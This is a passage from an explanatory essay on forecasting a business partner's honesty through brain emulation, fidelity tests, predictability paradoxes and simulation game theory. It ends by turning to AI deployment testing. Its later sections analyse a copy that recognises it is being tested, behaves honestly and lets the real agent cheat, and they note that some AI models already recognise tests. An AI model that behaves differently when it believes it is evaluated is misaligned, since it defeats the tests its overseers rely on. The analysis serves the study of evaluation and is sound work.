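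A copy of a human brain is much further off. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Costs could fall a lot further. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse connectome would take $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI tools have cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre pieces. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", but this isn't an independent estimate, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025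 report.

The scan would also kill your business partner. To map the synapses, a laboratory has to fix the brain chemically, slice it and photograph the slices. The roadmap concentrates on destructive scanning because it is the simplest approach. That would suit Shulman's organisation, which employs the copies, but it wouldn't help you, because you want to work with the original person. Someone would have to invent a harmless scan with the same resolution, and the rest of this section assumes that someone has.

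### Why the wiring is not enough

Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects another. Take a toy neuron with two inputs that fires when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

Each *x* is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is the strength of a connection, and *θ* is the neuron's threshold. If both strengths are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the neuron fires only when both inputs are active. Lower the threshold to 0.5 and either input is enough. Now change *w*₂ to −1, and it fires only when the first input is active and the second isn't. If the first input signalled unguarded money and the second signalled that someone was watching, these would be three very different characters with the same wiring. (No single neuron decides whether to steal, but the same ambiguity runs through the whole network.)

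The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who had attended the workshop, criticised the roadmap on these grounds in a MIRI interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address how to work out the rules of a system whose workings are unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider this problem unsolved. Recordings of brain activity could supply some of the missing strengths and thresholds, but very few data sets combine a wiring map with recordings from the same animal. Even then, many different settings may fit the recordings equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to stimulate neurons and measure the response, first in small animals, and use the results to learn how function depends on structure.

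Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, makes a broader sceptical case. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, known as neuromodulators, can change how a neuron behaves or silence a whole circuit. In *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones also influence aggression, and drugs can make someone calm or excited, probably without changing any of the wiring. A connectome includes none of this. He thinks that supporters of emulation then have two options, both bad for them:

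- The processes that matter may lie below the level of neurons. An emulation would then need far more data, perhaps so much that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future.
- Consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, a view that he takes from the philosopher Ned Block. An emulation might then feel nothing, and since wanting something seems to involve feeling, it might not want anything either. You couldn't tempt it with money.

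The first option is a strong objection to copying only the connectome, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. Their level 5 includes the state of the modulators. They wrote that modelling all these interactions is probably crucial, and that an emulation would very likely also need undiscovered modulators. The disagreement is therefore about how hard the chemistry is. They expected undiscovered modulators to cause only minor problems, which looks optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues found 17 years later that models still mostly leave out neuromodulation.

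The second option is less of a problem for prediction than it seems. You need to know what your partner would do, and that depends on signals from his brain to his muscles. If the emulation reproduces every step from seeing the bank balance to typing the transfer, it will type the transfer whether or not it feels any desire. A lack of feeling would spoil the forecast only if feeling changed what neurons do in some way that the emulation leaves out. In that case, the copy would probably behave oddly in ordinary life too, and you would notice. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

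An accurate copy of a brain also needs a simulated body and world. Stress, hunger and lack of sleep affect the brain partly through its chemical supply, so the simulated body has to provide the right hormones at the right times. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a convincing world for all the senses would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the brain needs. Their estimate covered sights, sounds and textures, but a test of fraud also needs a believable wife, auditor and supplier. Simulating those people well enough to fool someone who knows them could require emulating their brains too. The copy might also realize from its body that something is wrong. If the scan leaves out the spinal cord, the copy could spend months relearning how to stand, which your partner would be unlikely to mistake for ordinary life.

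### How to check a copy

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging emulations. The first standard benchmarks measure how well a model predicts neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of behaviour and of responses to deliberate disturbances.

The retests in the Stanford games showed that people don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so it would be a mistake to demand that the copy always do what your partner does. Sandberg and Bostrom allow emulations to differ from the original and from each other, as long as they stay within the range you would expect of the original if he had experienced the same noise.

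Suppose that in some situation your partner keeps an overpayment with probability *p*, and his copy does so with probability *q*. If each choice is independent, the chances of agreement are:

- *p*² + (1 − *p*)² for two choices by him
- *q*² + (1 − *q*)² for two choices by the copy
- *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) for one choice by each

Here are the results for three possible copies of a man who keeps the money 30% of the time.

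| Copy | Man agrees with himself | Copy agrees with itself | Man agrees with copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (keeps it 30% of the time) | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Always honest (0%) | 58% | 100% | 70% |
| Too dishonest (70%) | 58% | 58% | 42% |

The copy that never steals agrees with him more often than the faithful one does, because always choosing his likelier action is the best way to match a single choice. A developer who kept adjusting an emulation to maximise agreement would therefore remove the behaviour you were looking for. To avoid this, you can combine the three rates:

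(man with himself) + (copy with itself) − 2 × (man with copy) = 2(*p* − *q*)²

This is zero only if the copy has the right probability. For the always-honest copy it is 0.58 + 1 − 1.40 = 0.18, which correctly gives a gap of 0.3 between *p* and *q*. You can average the result over many situations, so you need only two choices from your partner in each. He may repeat his first choice because he remembers it, which would make him look more consistent than he is. The second situation should therefore be equivalent to the first but not recognisable as the same one.

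This only works for behaviour that you can safely watch him repeat, such as handling small overpayments. You can't check how often he would empty the account without giving him chances to do it. An emulation that passes the small tests is still more likely than a digital twin to be right about whether he would empty the account, provided its behaviour has the same causes as his. Disturbing both the man and the copy helps to test this. For example, you could keep him awake all night, do the equivalent to the copy, and see whether both become equally careless.

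As another check, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the same brain at different levels of detail to see whether the results differ. This compares one simulation with another, so you could also use it on predictions about embezzlement. If your partner's copy takes the money in 40% of simulated crises at level 5 and in 15% at level 6, then level 5 was leaving out something important. If the two rates match, that is some evidence that level 5 is enough, though both levels could still be missing the same thing.

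### How the copy and the man drift apart

Even a perfect scan of the brain's structure would miss its activity at that moment. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose its memory of the period just before the scan. They doubt it would lose much more, since people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have recovered and were still themselves. The lost memory would matter for prediction if, for example, your partner had decided to cheat you on the afternoon of the scan.

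After the scan, small differences can grow. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting states lead to very different ones. In a chaotic system, a small gap *d*₀ grows roughly as

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ × e^(*λt*)

where *λ* is the rate of growth. The time until the gap reaches some size *D* is ln(*D*/*d*₀)/*λ*. Because of the logarithm, a better scan helps surprisingly little. If the gap grows tenfold every hour, making the scan a thousand times more precise keeps the copy on track for only three more hours. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to alter activity across a human brain, and treats the answer as unknown.

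So you may quickly lose the ability to predict exactly what your partner will do on the afternoon of March 9, but you may still be able to predict the probabilities of his actions for much longer. Aaronson makes a similar point about the weather. Adding a butterfly to the atmosphere could change whether a storm hits Shanghai on a given day next year. But if a forecaster with the best possible measurements put the chance at 23%, the butterfly would hardly change that figure, because it already averages over millions of other small disturbances. Similarly, a thousand simulations of your partner with different neural noise could differ on any particular afternoon and still give the right rate of fraud.

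People differ from the weather in that a single bad decision can change the rest of someone's life. Suppose that in half of the simulated futures your business partner borrows a little from the business in the first year, nobody notices, and he goes on to steal regularly. In the other half he never starts. Watching only one of these futures, for however long, wouldn't show you how likely he is to become a thief.

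The forecast can also become less accurate over time, because the real partner's life may change after the scan. Suppose his chance of committing fraud in any year is 0.5%, but each year there is a 5% chance that something, such as a gambling habit, permanently raises it to 10%. The chance that this has happened within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. His average risk in the next year is then about 2.6%, five times the risk estimated from the copy on the day of the scan.

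You could avoid this by running the copy through five years of simulated life, if you knew how often people develop gambling habits. But the emulation would have to be much better than one that only runs for an afternoon. Most connections in an adult brain last for months, but some change within hours or days, and a copy that doesn't change in the same way will gradually stop being like him. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days. For a partnership lasting years, it would probably be safer to scan him again every so often.

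### Could physics rule out a perfect copy?

So far, the copy has failed to predict exactly what your partner will do but has still given the right probabilities. Aaronson explores the possibility that the laws of physics prevent anyone from getting even the probabilities right, though he is sceptical of it.

He starts from the no-cloning theorem, which states that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances of measuring 0 or 1. Suppose a machine could copy the plain states, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine would have to turn the mixture into

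α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are equal only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every mixture of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

Aaronson's argument depends on Knightian uncertainty, which you can't reliably express even as a probability. Ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability very accurately, and an emulation with a random number generator could reproduce it. He proposes that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have states that trace back to the beginning of the universe, with no measurable object along the way that would reveal their probabilities. If one of your partner's decisions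 depended on a freebit, no copy could give you the right probability for it.

Several things would have to be true for this to happen:

- Freebits would have to exist and reach the brain. Aaronson considers photons left over from the early universe, but he notes that the hot gas that emitted them might have fixed their probabilities, and that someone deep in a mine would receive none.
- The brain would have to amplify them in time to affect a decision. A photon might disturb a few molecules near an ion channel, which opens and makes a neuron fire, and other neurons then follow.
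- The photon must not leave other large traces, or a predictor could learn its state from those without touching the brain.
- There must be no clear gap between the details that matter for thought and the quantum details that nobody can copy. If there is a gap, a scanner could record everything relevant and replace the rest with ordinary noise.

Aaronson illustrates the last condition with a computer program that breaks ties using the movements of a gerbil in a box. You could replace the gerbil with a random number generator and still have the same program. He considers this the most serious objection to his idea, and answers that a brain's noise may be harder to replace.

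The other main objection is that heat overwhelms such small effects. Molecules in a warm brain constantly collide with energies of around 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation can usually ignore anything smaller. The average photon from the early universe now carries about 10⁻²² joules, roughly a fortieth of that. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated that delicate quantum states in neurons collapse about ten billion times faster than neurons work. That counts heavily against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, but less against Aaronson's argument, which only needs a quantum state to trigger a larger change once, not to survive in the brain.

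A simple model shows how heat could wash a freebit out. Suppose a neuron fires when its input plus random noise exceeds a threshold, and the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation *σ*. An extra push of size *δ* changes the chance of firing by at most

*δ* / (*σ*√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 × *δ*/*σ*

If the push is a thousandth of the noise, the chance of firing changes by at most 0.04 percentage points, even for a neuron right at its threshold. Aaronson replies that brains, unlike the weather, seem balanced between order and chaos, so one neuron's firing could plausibly shift the odds of a whole decision. But anything that amplified the push would also amplify the noise around it. His argument works only if much of the noise also comes from freebits, so that it has no dependable *σ*. Neuroscientists usually model ion channels as opening at random with fixed probabilities, which suggests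 that the noise doesn't come from freebits. However, one neuroscientist, Christof Koch, has said that nobody knows how much of this randomness is quantum in origin. Heat is the more likely source, but the question is still open.

If Aaronson's idea were right, you could still learn a lot from a copy. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts people's dinner orders and choice of socks, but is regularly wrong about their most important decisions. A first theft could be one of those. But a tiny push makes little difference to a man who is nowhere near stealing, so the copy could show that your partner leaves the money alone while the business is healthy. You would lose precision in the finely balanced cases. When the business is close to insolvency, you might know only that the chance he steals is between 20% and 60%, rather than that it is 40%. With near-insolvency in 2% of futures, the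 overall risk that he steals would be between 0.4% and 1.2%, and you would want the business to keep a cash reserve whether the risk was 0.4% or 1.2%.

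## What happens when the person knows that he may be simulated?

Unlike a storm, whose course doesn't depend on the forecast, your partner may behave differently once he hears what you expect him to do, or learns that you can find out by simulating him. So far, we have assumed that neither he nor his copy knows about simulation, but both would know about it if people commonly tested each other this way.

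### Telling him what he will do

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person contrapredictive if he cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about anything else he could gain from a choice. If you tell such a person that he will turn his head to the left, he turns it to the right, so no prediction you tell him about his next move will come true.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this as an equation. Let *P* be what you tell him, with 1 for fraud and 0 for honesty, and let *A* be what he then does. Your prediction is correct if *P* = *A*. But he always does the opposite, so *A* = 1 − *P*, and you would need

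*P* = 1 − *P*

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the equation. Knowing more about the person doesn't help, because the equation stays the same. The problem also doesn't require free will or even a human being. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red and a green light that takes as input a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one.

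Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If the laws of nature are deterministic, anyone who knew them and the exact state of the world at one moment should be able to calculate everything that follows, including which light comes on. Rummens and Cuypers answer that only an observer outside the universe could always do this. A forecaster inside it has to write down or speak the prediction, and that physical event can affect the outcome. Dorst discusses two other explanations from Jenann Ismael and defends the first. In 2016 she suggested that laws of nature are just patterns in everything that ever happens, so nobody can know them all while such a device is still in the future. In 2019 she suggested that some facts about the starting conditions are unknowable. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, disputes that the paradox makes a deterministic universe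 unpredictable.

You can test your partner without settling that argument, because the problem only arises if he hears the prediction. If you seal it in an envelope, it can be right. You can also find out how he would react to hearing it, by telling one copy that it will steal and another that it won't. If he is contrapredictive, the first copy leaves the money alone and the second takes it. You then know what the real man would do after either announcement, but you can't tell him a prediction that will come true.

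A prediction may be hard to keep secret, because acting on it can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent hasn't announced a prediction, but the driver understands that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result. Similarly, if your partner knows that you simulate people before signing, your signature will tell him that his copy passed. The test should therefore tempt a copy that believes it has already passed, because the real partner will believe the same.

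A swindler wants you to predict that he will be honest so that he can take the money. He doesn't care about proving you wrong, so he isn't contrapredictive. If the copy that believes it has passed the test still leaves the money alone, you can sign and tell your partner why, and your prediction will be right.

### Could he work out a secret prediction?

Scriven's main, stronger claim was that your prediction will fail even if you seal it in an envelope, provided the person is determined to prove it wrong, has all your information about him, and can do the same calculations. He would work out what you must have written and do something else. So your information can't have implied a correct prediction, because he would have found it and made it false.

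In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both people can finish calculating. To predict your partner, you have to work through his reasoning, which includes his attempt to work through yours, so the more calculation either of you does, the more the other needs. They saw no reason to think that both of you could ever do enough. If you finish and he doesn't, he never learns the prediction and can't defy it. If he can keep calculating longer than you can, you have to guess. Scriven had therefore shown that any given forecaster could meet someone he can't predict, but not that anyone could be unpredictable to every forecaster.

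Your partner is unlikely to out-calculate a company with the computers to emulate him. He would do better to buy the same test, if the company would sell it to him, and learn in advance which temptations his copy gives in to. He might use this knowledge to become more honest or to plan a theft, but either way he would have changed somewhat since you scanned him.

He could also choose at random. If he has *n* equally likely options, you will guess right once in *n* attempts on average, and Scriven noted that people can often give themselves more options. His example was a bombing campaign in which the defenders stop 75% of attacks on whichever city they concentrate on. With two possible targets, they stop 37.5% of all attacks, and with five only 15%. A partner who knows five ways to steal is also hard to stop if you can guard only one account. But if you can predict that he will steal, you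 know that you shouldn't sign, even if you can't predict how he will do it.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

If you announce a probability of 50%, you will be right even about someone who tries to defy your prediction. Scriven thought that announcing a probability was no safer than announcing what the person will do, because someone who hears that he will do something *r*% of the time can do it (100 − *r*)% of the time. But when *r* is 50, the two percentages are equal. The equation *P* = 1 − *P* is solved by *P* = ½, though it has no solution if *P* must be 0 or 1.

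Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) had already shown in *The Predictability of Social Events* that this works much more generally, and Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls that year. Suppose that announcing a forecast *P* leads to an outcome *R*(*P*), where both are shares between 0 and 1. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a correct public forecast exists if *R* stays within fixed limits and is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

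A forecast *P* is correct when the gap *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero. The gap can't be negative at *P* = 0, because *R* is never below 0, and it can't be positive at *P* = 1, because *R* is never above 1. So if the gap has no jumps, it must be zero at some *P* from 0 to 1. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

As an invented example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, she loses half a point, because some of her supporters no longer think she needs them. If a pollster published 60%, she would get 55%. The correct public forecast is the solution of

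*P* = 60 − 0.5 × (*P* − 50)

which is about 56.7%.

Scriven objected that *R* may jump at 50%, because the expected winner changes there. Suppose another candidate would get 54% without a poll, but supporters worth 8% of the vote desert her if a poll shows her winning. She then gets 46% if the forecast is above 50% and 54% if it is below 50%, so no forecast is correct.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

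These results would matter to a company that published how many of its thousand branch managers it expected to steal. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. If most managers were trackers and believed the company, a forecast of widespread theft could come true only because the company had published it. With a single partner, *R* is the chance that he commits fraud after you tell him your estimate. *R* could easily jump, because he may behave quite differently once he thinks you don't trust him.

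### A trust game with a $7,000 simulation

If your partner knows you might simulate him, that can change what he does, even if you never tell him your prediction. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied simulation games, in which one player can give up some of their payoff to simulate the other and learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings. The same payoffs can be used for you and your partner.

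You can entrust him with $100,000. If he is honest, the business makes a profit of $50,000, which you split equally. If he commits fraud, he takes the whole $150,000. For $7,000 you can first run a perfect simulation of him, and he either doesn't know whether you ran it or can't act on that knowledge. The table shows what each of you gains in thousands of dollars, with your figure first.

| | He is honest | He commits fraud |
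|---|---|---|
| You trust him without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| You walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| You simulate, and trust him only if the copy is honest | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, you would refuse the deal. If you trust him, he gets 150 from fraud and only 25 from honesty, so you would expect fraud.

Simulation doesn't completely solve this. If he were always honest, each simulation would waste $7,000, so you would be tempted to skip it. But if you always skipped it, he would steal. The stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only his own. In this one, you sometimes simulate him and he sometimes steals.

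Let *z* be the chance that you simulate him, and suppose that you otherwise trust him blindly. If he is honest, he gets 25 either way. If he commits fraud, he gets 150 when you haven't simulated him and nothing when you have. He will only mix honesty and fraud if they pay equally well:

150 × (1 − *z*) = 25, so *z* = 5/6

Now let *p* be the chance that he commits fraud. Trusting him blindly is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 25 − 125*p*, on average. Simulating him is worth 18(1 − *p*) − 7*p*, or 18 − 25*p*. You will only mix the two if they are equally good:

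25 − 125*p* = 18 − 25*p*, so *p* = 0.07

So he plans fraud 7% of the time and you simulate him five times in six. Your average gain is $25,000 − 0.07 × $125,000 = $16,250, and his is $25,000. Without simulation you would both have got nothing. Most of the planned frauds fail, since he only gets the money when you haven't simulated him. He succeeds in 0.07 × 1/6, or about 1.2%, of deals.

The 7% could mean that a man decides at random whether to steal, but it could also mean that seven in every hundred prospective partners plan to steal and the rest don't.

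You can still both end up with nothing. If you think the chance of fraud is 72% or more, simulating him isn't worth $7,000, because 18 − 25*p* is then zero or negative. You walk away without simulating, and he has no reason to become honest, because he gets nothing either way.

### What happens when simulation gets cheaper

Kovařík and colleagues show that you don't run more simulations as the price falls. The rate at which you simulate has to keep him indifferent between 25 and 150 × (1 − *z*), and neither depends on what you pay. His rate of fraud falls with the price instead. If a simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, the second equation gives *p* = *c*/100, and your average gain is 25 − 1.25*c*.

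| Price of a simulation | Chance that he plans fraud | How often you simulate | Your average gain | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

At $20,000 your gain falls to zero, and above that price you would walk away. He therefore has a good reason to bring the price below $20,000, for example by sharing his records, but he gains no money from lowering it further. You gain $1,250 for every $1,000 the price falls below $20,000, because you pay less and he also cheats less.

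How often you need to simulate him depends on how much he could steal. If he could take only $50,000, simulating him half the time would be enough, since his expected take would be $50,000 × (1 − 1/2) = $25,000.

All of this assumes that he cares only about money and knows how often you simulate. Some people prefer honesty for its own sake, as in the *Honest Lies* experiment, so real partners might steal less often than the equilibrium predicts. But you don't know before you sign whether your partner is one of them.

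### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle, provided that the simulation takes few enough resources. By this obstacle they mean that if the simulated player could make a binding promise, he would choose one that leaves both players better off than they could be without it.

In a purely competitive game, simulation can't help the simulated player. For example, suppose you and your partner each pick a number, and he pays you a dollar if they match, but you pay him a dollar if they don't. If you can simulate him, you can match his number every time. Negotiating how to split a fixed sum is similar, so he might happily let you simulate him to show his honesty, but only after you agree on his share.

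Simulation can also help only the person being simulated. In this game from the same paper, your gain again comes first:

| | He picks left | He picks right |
|---|---|---|
| You pick up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You pick down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, he picks left, because that is better for him whatever you do. You therefore pick down and get 2, while he gets 1. If he expects you to simulate him and respond to what you see, he picks right instead, because you will then pick up and he will get 2. Your gain falls from 2 to 1. This can happen even if the simulation is free and you don't have to use it. A stubborn negotiator could benefit in the same way if you simulated him and learned that he really would walk away from anything less than 60%.

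In another of their games, simulation hurts both players. You and your partner can start a business that earns each of you 100. He protects his share with a four-letter password. If you guess the password, you get 200, but a wrong guess sends you to jail, which counts as −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so you would never try. But if you could cheaply simulate him choosing the password, you would steal his money. He would expect this and refuse to start the business. A simulation that lets you check whether your partner is honest might also let you rob him, so he needs some reason to trust you too.

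In some games, both players do best if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. For example, a deal with another player might be unfair to you if you never simulated him, and to him if you always did.

### A partner who leaves it to chance

The 2023 paper assumes that a simulation reveals exactly what someone will do, even if he decides at random. But a copy of a brain might give you only the right probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a game in which the second player sends a robot to act for him, and the simulation reveals how likely the robot is to cheat but not whether it will.

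In their example, you lend $100,000 and an honest partner makes a profit of $40,000, which you share equally. A dishonest one keeps your $100,000. A simulation costs $2,000. If the chance that he is honest is *h*, trusting him is worth

20*h* − 100(1 − *h*) = 120*h* − 100

in thousands of dollars. This is positive if *h* is above 83.3%.

Suppose he starts with *h* at 100% and considers lowering it to 99%, or even 95%. You would see this in the simulation and trust him anyway, because the deal is still good for you. At 85%, you gain $2,000 from the deal, which is what the simulation cost. But you have already spent that money by the time you see the result, so you would still trust him at 83.5%, where you gain only $200. He can expect this, so he will choose 83.5%, and you would be paying $2,000 to gain $200. You therefore don't simulate him. He then has no reason to be honest, and you walk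 away, just as you would if simulation didn't exist.

They prove that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting. This applies to your partner, who will know whether you have given him the money.

It can help if you are able to trust him partially without him knowing. Suppose that under partial trust you each gain $10,000 if he is honest, but he can steal only $25,000 if he isn't. Their example is secretly registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Full trust is now better for you than partial trust only if

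120*h* − 100 ≥ 35*h* − 25, so *h* ≥ 75/85, or about 88%

If he wants your full trust, he can't go below 88%, and at that level you make enough to pay for simulations. In equilibrium, he usually chooses 88% but sometimes chooses guaranteed fraud, and you sometimes simulate him and sometimes trust him partially without simulating him. Their figures imply that he chooses guaranteed fraud 8% of the time and you simulate him 31% of the time. On average, you gain about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

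I doubt that many people could exploit you this way by willpower alone. A programmer can set a robot's chance of cheating to 16.5%, but if your partner has a 10% chance of giving in to a temptation, that is probably part of his character rather than a level he chose because you would tolerate it. However, he could tie his decision to an outside event, such as stealing only if it rains on the day of a payment. You could then learn his rule by simulating him, but you still wouldn't know whether it would rain that day.

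Randomness can also solve the password problem. If he chooses his password with a random number generator, his copy will almost certainly choose a different one, so simulating him won't help you steal his money. He has to choose it after the scan, though, because the copy will remember anything he already knew.

### When the simulation misses some frauds

Both papers also assume that the simulation is accurate. The arithmetic below, which comes from neither paper, extends the $7,000 example to a simulation that makes mistakes.

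Suppose that when your partner is going to commit fraud, his copy looks honest a share *m* of the time. Suppose also that the copy of an honest man always looks honest. If you simulate your partner every time, he gets 25 from honesty and an average of 150*m* from fraud. Fraud pays better if

150*m* > 25, so *m* > 1/6

If the simulation misses more than one fraud in six, he gains by cheating even if you always simulate him. For a lower miss rate *m*, the same method as before gives an equilibrium in which you simulate him with probability (5/6)/(1 − *m*) and he plans fraud with probability 0.07/(1 − *m*).

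| Frauds missed (*m*) | How often you simulate | Chance that he plans fraud | Your average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 7.0% | $16,250 |
| 5% | 88% | 7.4% | $15,800 |
| 10% | 93% | 7.8% | $15,300 |
| 15% | 98% | 8.2% | $14,700 |
| 20% | never | you walk away | $0 |

Missed frauds do you little harm as long as the simulation misses no more than one in six. Beyond that limit, fraud is more profitable than honesty and the deal no longer works. False alarms lower the limit because they make honesty less profitable. If the simulation wrongly rejected 10% of honest partners, an honest man would gain only 22.5 on average, and fraud would be more profitable once the simulation missed more than 15% of frauds.

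Today's digital twins are nowhere near accurate enough to deter theft. In the Stanford trust game, about 46% of the people in the less generous half had twins, built from interviews, in the more generous half. If a simulation missed 46% of frauds, any partner who cared only about money would steal.

You can make up for a poor simulation by limiting how much he can steal. The highest miss rate *m* you can tolerate is his gain from honesty divided by his gain from fraud. If he could steal at most $75,000, you could tolerate missing one fraud in three. With a miss rate of 46%, you would have to keep the amount he could steal below about $54,000.

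He might also deliberately make the simulation inaccurate. Kovařík and colleagues warn that someone could hand over fake source code for an AI agent, or change the program after sharing its code. A person can't easily hand over a fake brain, but he can control what he knows when his brain is scanned. For example, he could ask a friend to look for weaknesses in your accounts and tell him about them the week after the scan. His copy would know about the request but not the weaknesses, so it might never get the chance to use them unless you also simulated the friend.

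### What the copy has reason to do

Suppose your partner is alone with the accounts and can take the money. He knows that you run *N* simulations of exactly this moment and sign with him only if his copy is honest in all of them. He could be the real man, whom you have already signed with, or a copy in one of the simulations, and everything looks the same to him either way.

He might reason that the real man and all the copies will do the same thing, because they are the same person facing the same choice. If they all steal, you never sign and the real man gets nothing, whereas he gets $25,000 if they are all honest. He should leave the money alone even if there is only one simulation.

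Perhaps he thinks instead that his choice now can't affect what the others do. Suppose the others are all honest. If he is the real man, stealing gains him an extra $125,000. If he is a copy, stealing costs the real man $25,000. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of the *N* copies or the real man, his chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1), and honesty is at least as good as stealing when

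25 × *N*/(*N* + 1) ≥ 125 × 1/(*N* + 1), so *N* ≥ 5

With a thousand simulations, he has a strong reason to be honest. Philosophers have argued for decades about which kind of reasoning is right, often using the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town. After they arrive, he has nothing to gain by paying. Your partner is in the same position once you have signed. Kovařík and colleagues note that you can view the hitchhiker case as a variant of the trust game in which the driver always predicts what the man will do.

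Both arguments for honesty assume that a copy cares what happens to the real man. A copy that cares only about itself will steal, because stealing makes it rich if it is real and does it no harm if it isn't. The real man would reason the same way and steal too, so you would be right not to sign. The test works whichever way he reasons, as long as the copy is faithful and can't tell which one it is.

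However, he may be honest only because he thinks he could be in a test. If he knows that you simulate only the first year of the business, he can be sure in the second year that he is real, and his copies' honesty in the first year may no longer predict what he will do. You could avoid this by simulating later years too, and by not telling him when the simulations end.

If the simulated copy can tell that it is being tested, the result is worthless, because the copy can act honestly to get the real person a deal and the real person can then steal. Some AI models already recognise tests, and Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

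Suppose the copy has an independent probability *r* of recognising each simulation, and that it behaves honestly when it does and steals otherwise. It is honest in all *N* simulations with probability *r*ᴺ, so by the earlier calculation fraud is worthwhile if *r*ᴺ is more than 1/6. With one simulation, *r* has to be above about 17%, and with ten, above about 84%. But if the same flaw reveals every simulation to the copy, running ten is no more likely to catch it stealing than running one.

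Your partner could be more careful still and steal only when he has proof that he is in the real world. Suppose he and his brother share a childhood joke that they have never told anyone else. The simulated copy of your partner remembers the joke because it has his memories, but whoever wrote the simulated brother's lines has never heard it. Before touching the money, your partner phones his brother and says the first half of the joke. If his brother doesn't finish it, he leaves the money alone. The simulated brother fails this test in all thousand simulations, so you see your partner act honestly every time. In the real world, his brother finishes the joke and your partner steals the money.

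## How closely do simulated deployments forecast what an AI system does after release?

Your test of how your partner would handle the phone call falls short of the real call because you had to invent his brother's lines. A company testing an AI system can often avoid this. It has the system itself and, if people already use an earlier version, records of what they wrote.

### What copying an AI system fixes

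A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can copy the weights exactly and reset the copy after each run. Agent fidelity is then close to perfect, because the simulation doesn't rely on a scan that could contain errors or an interview in which a person could embellish.

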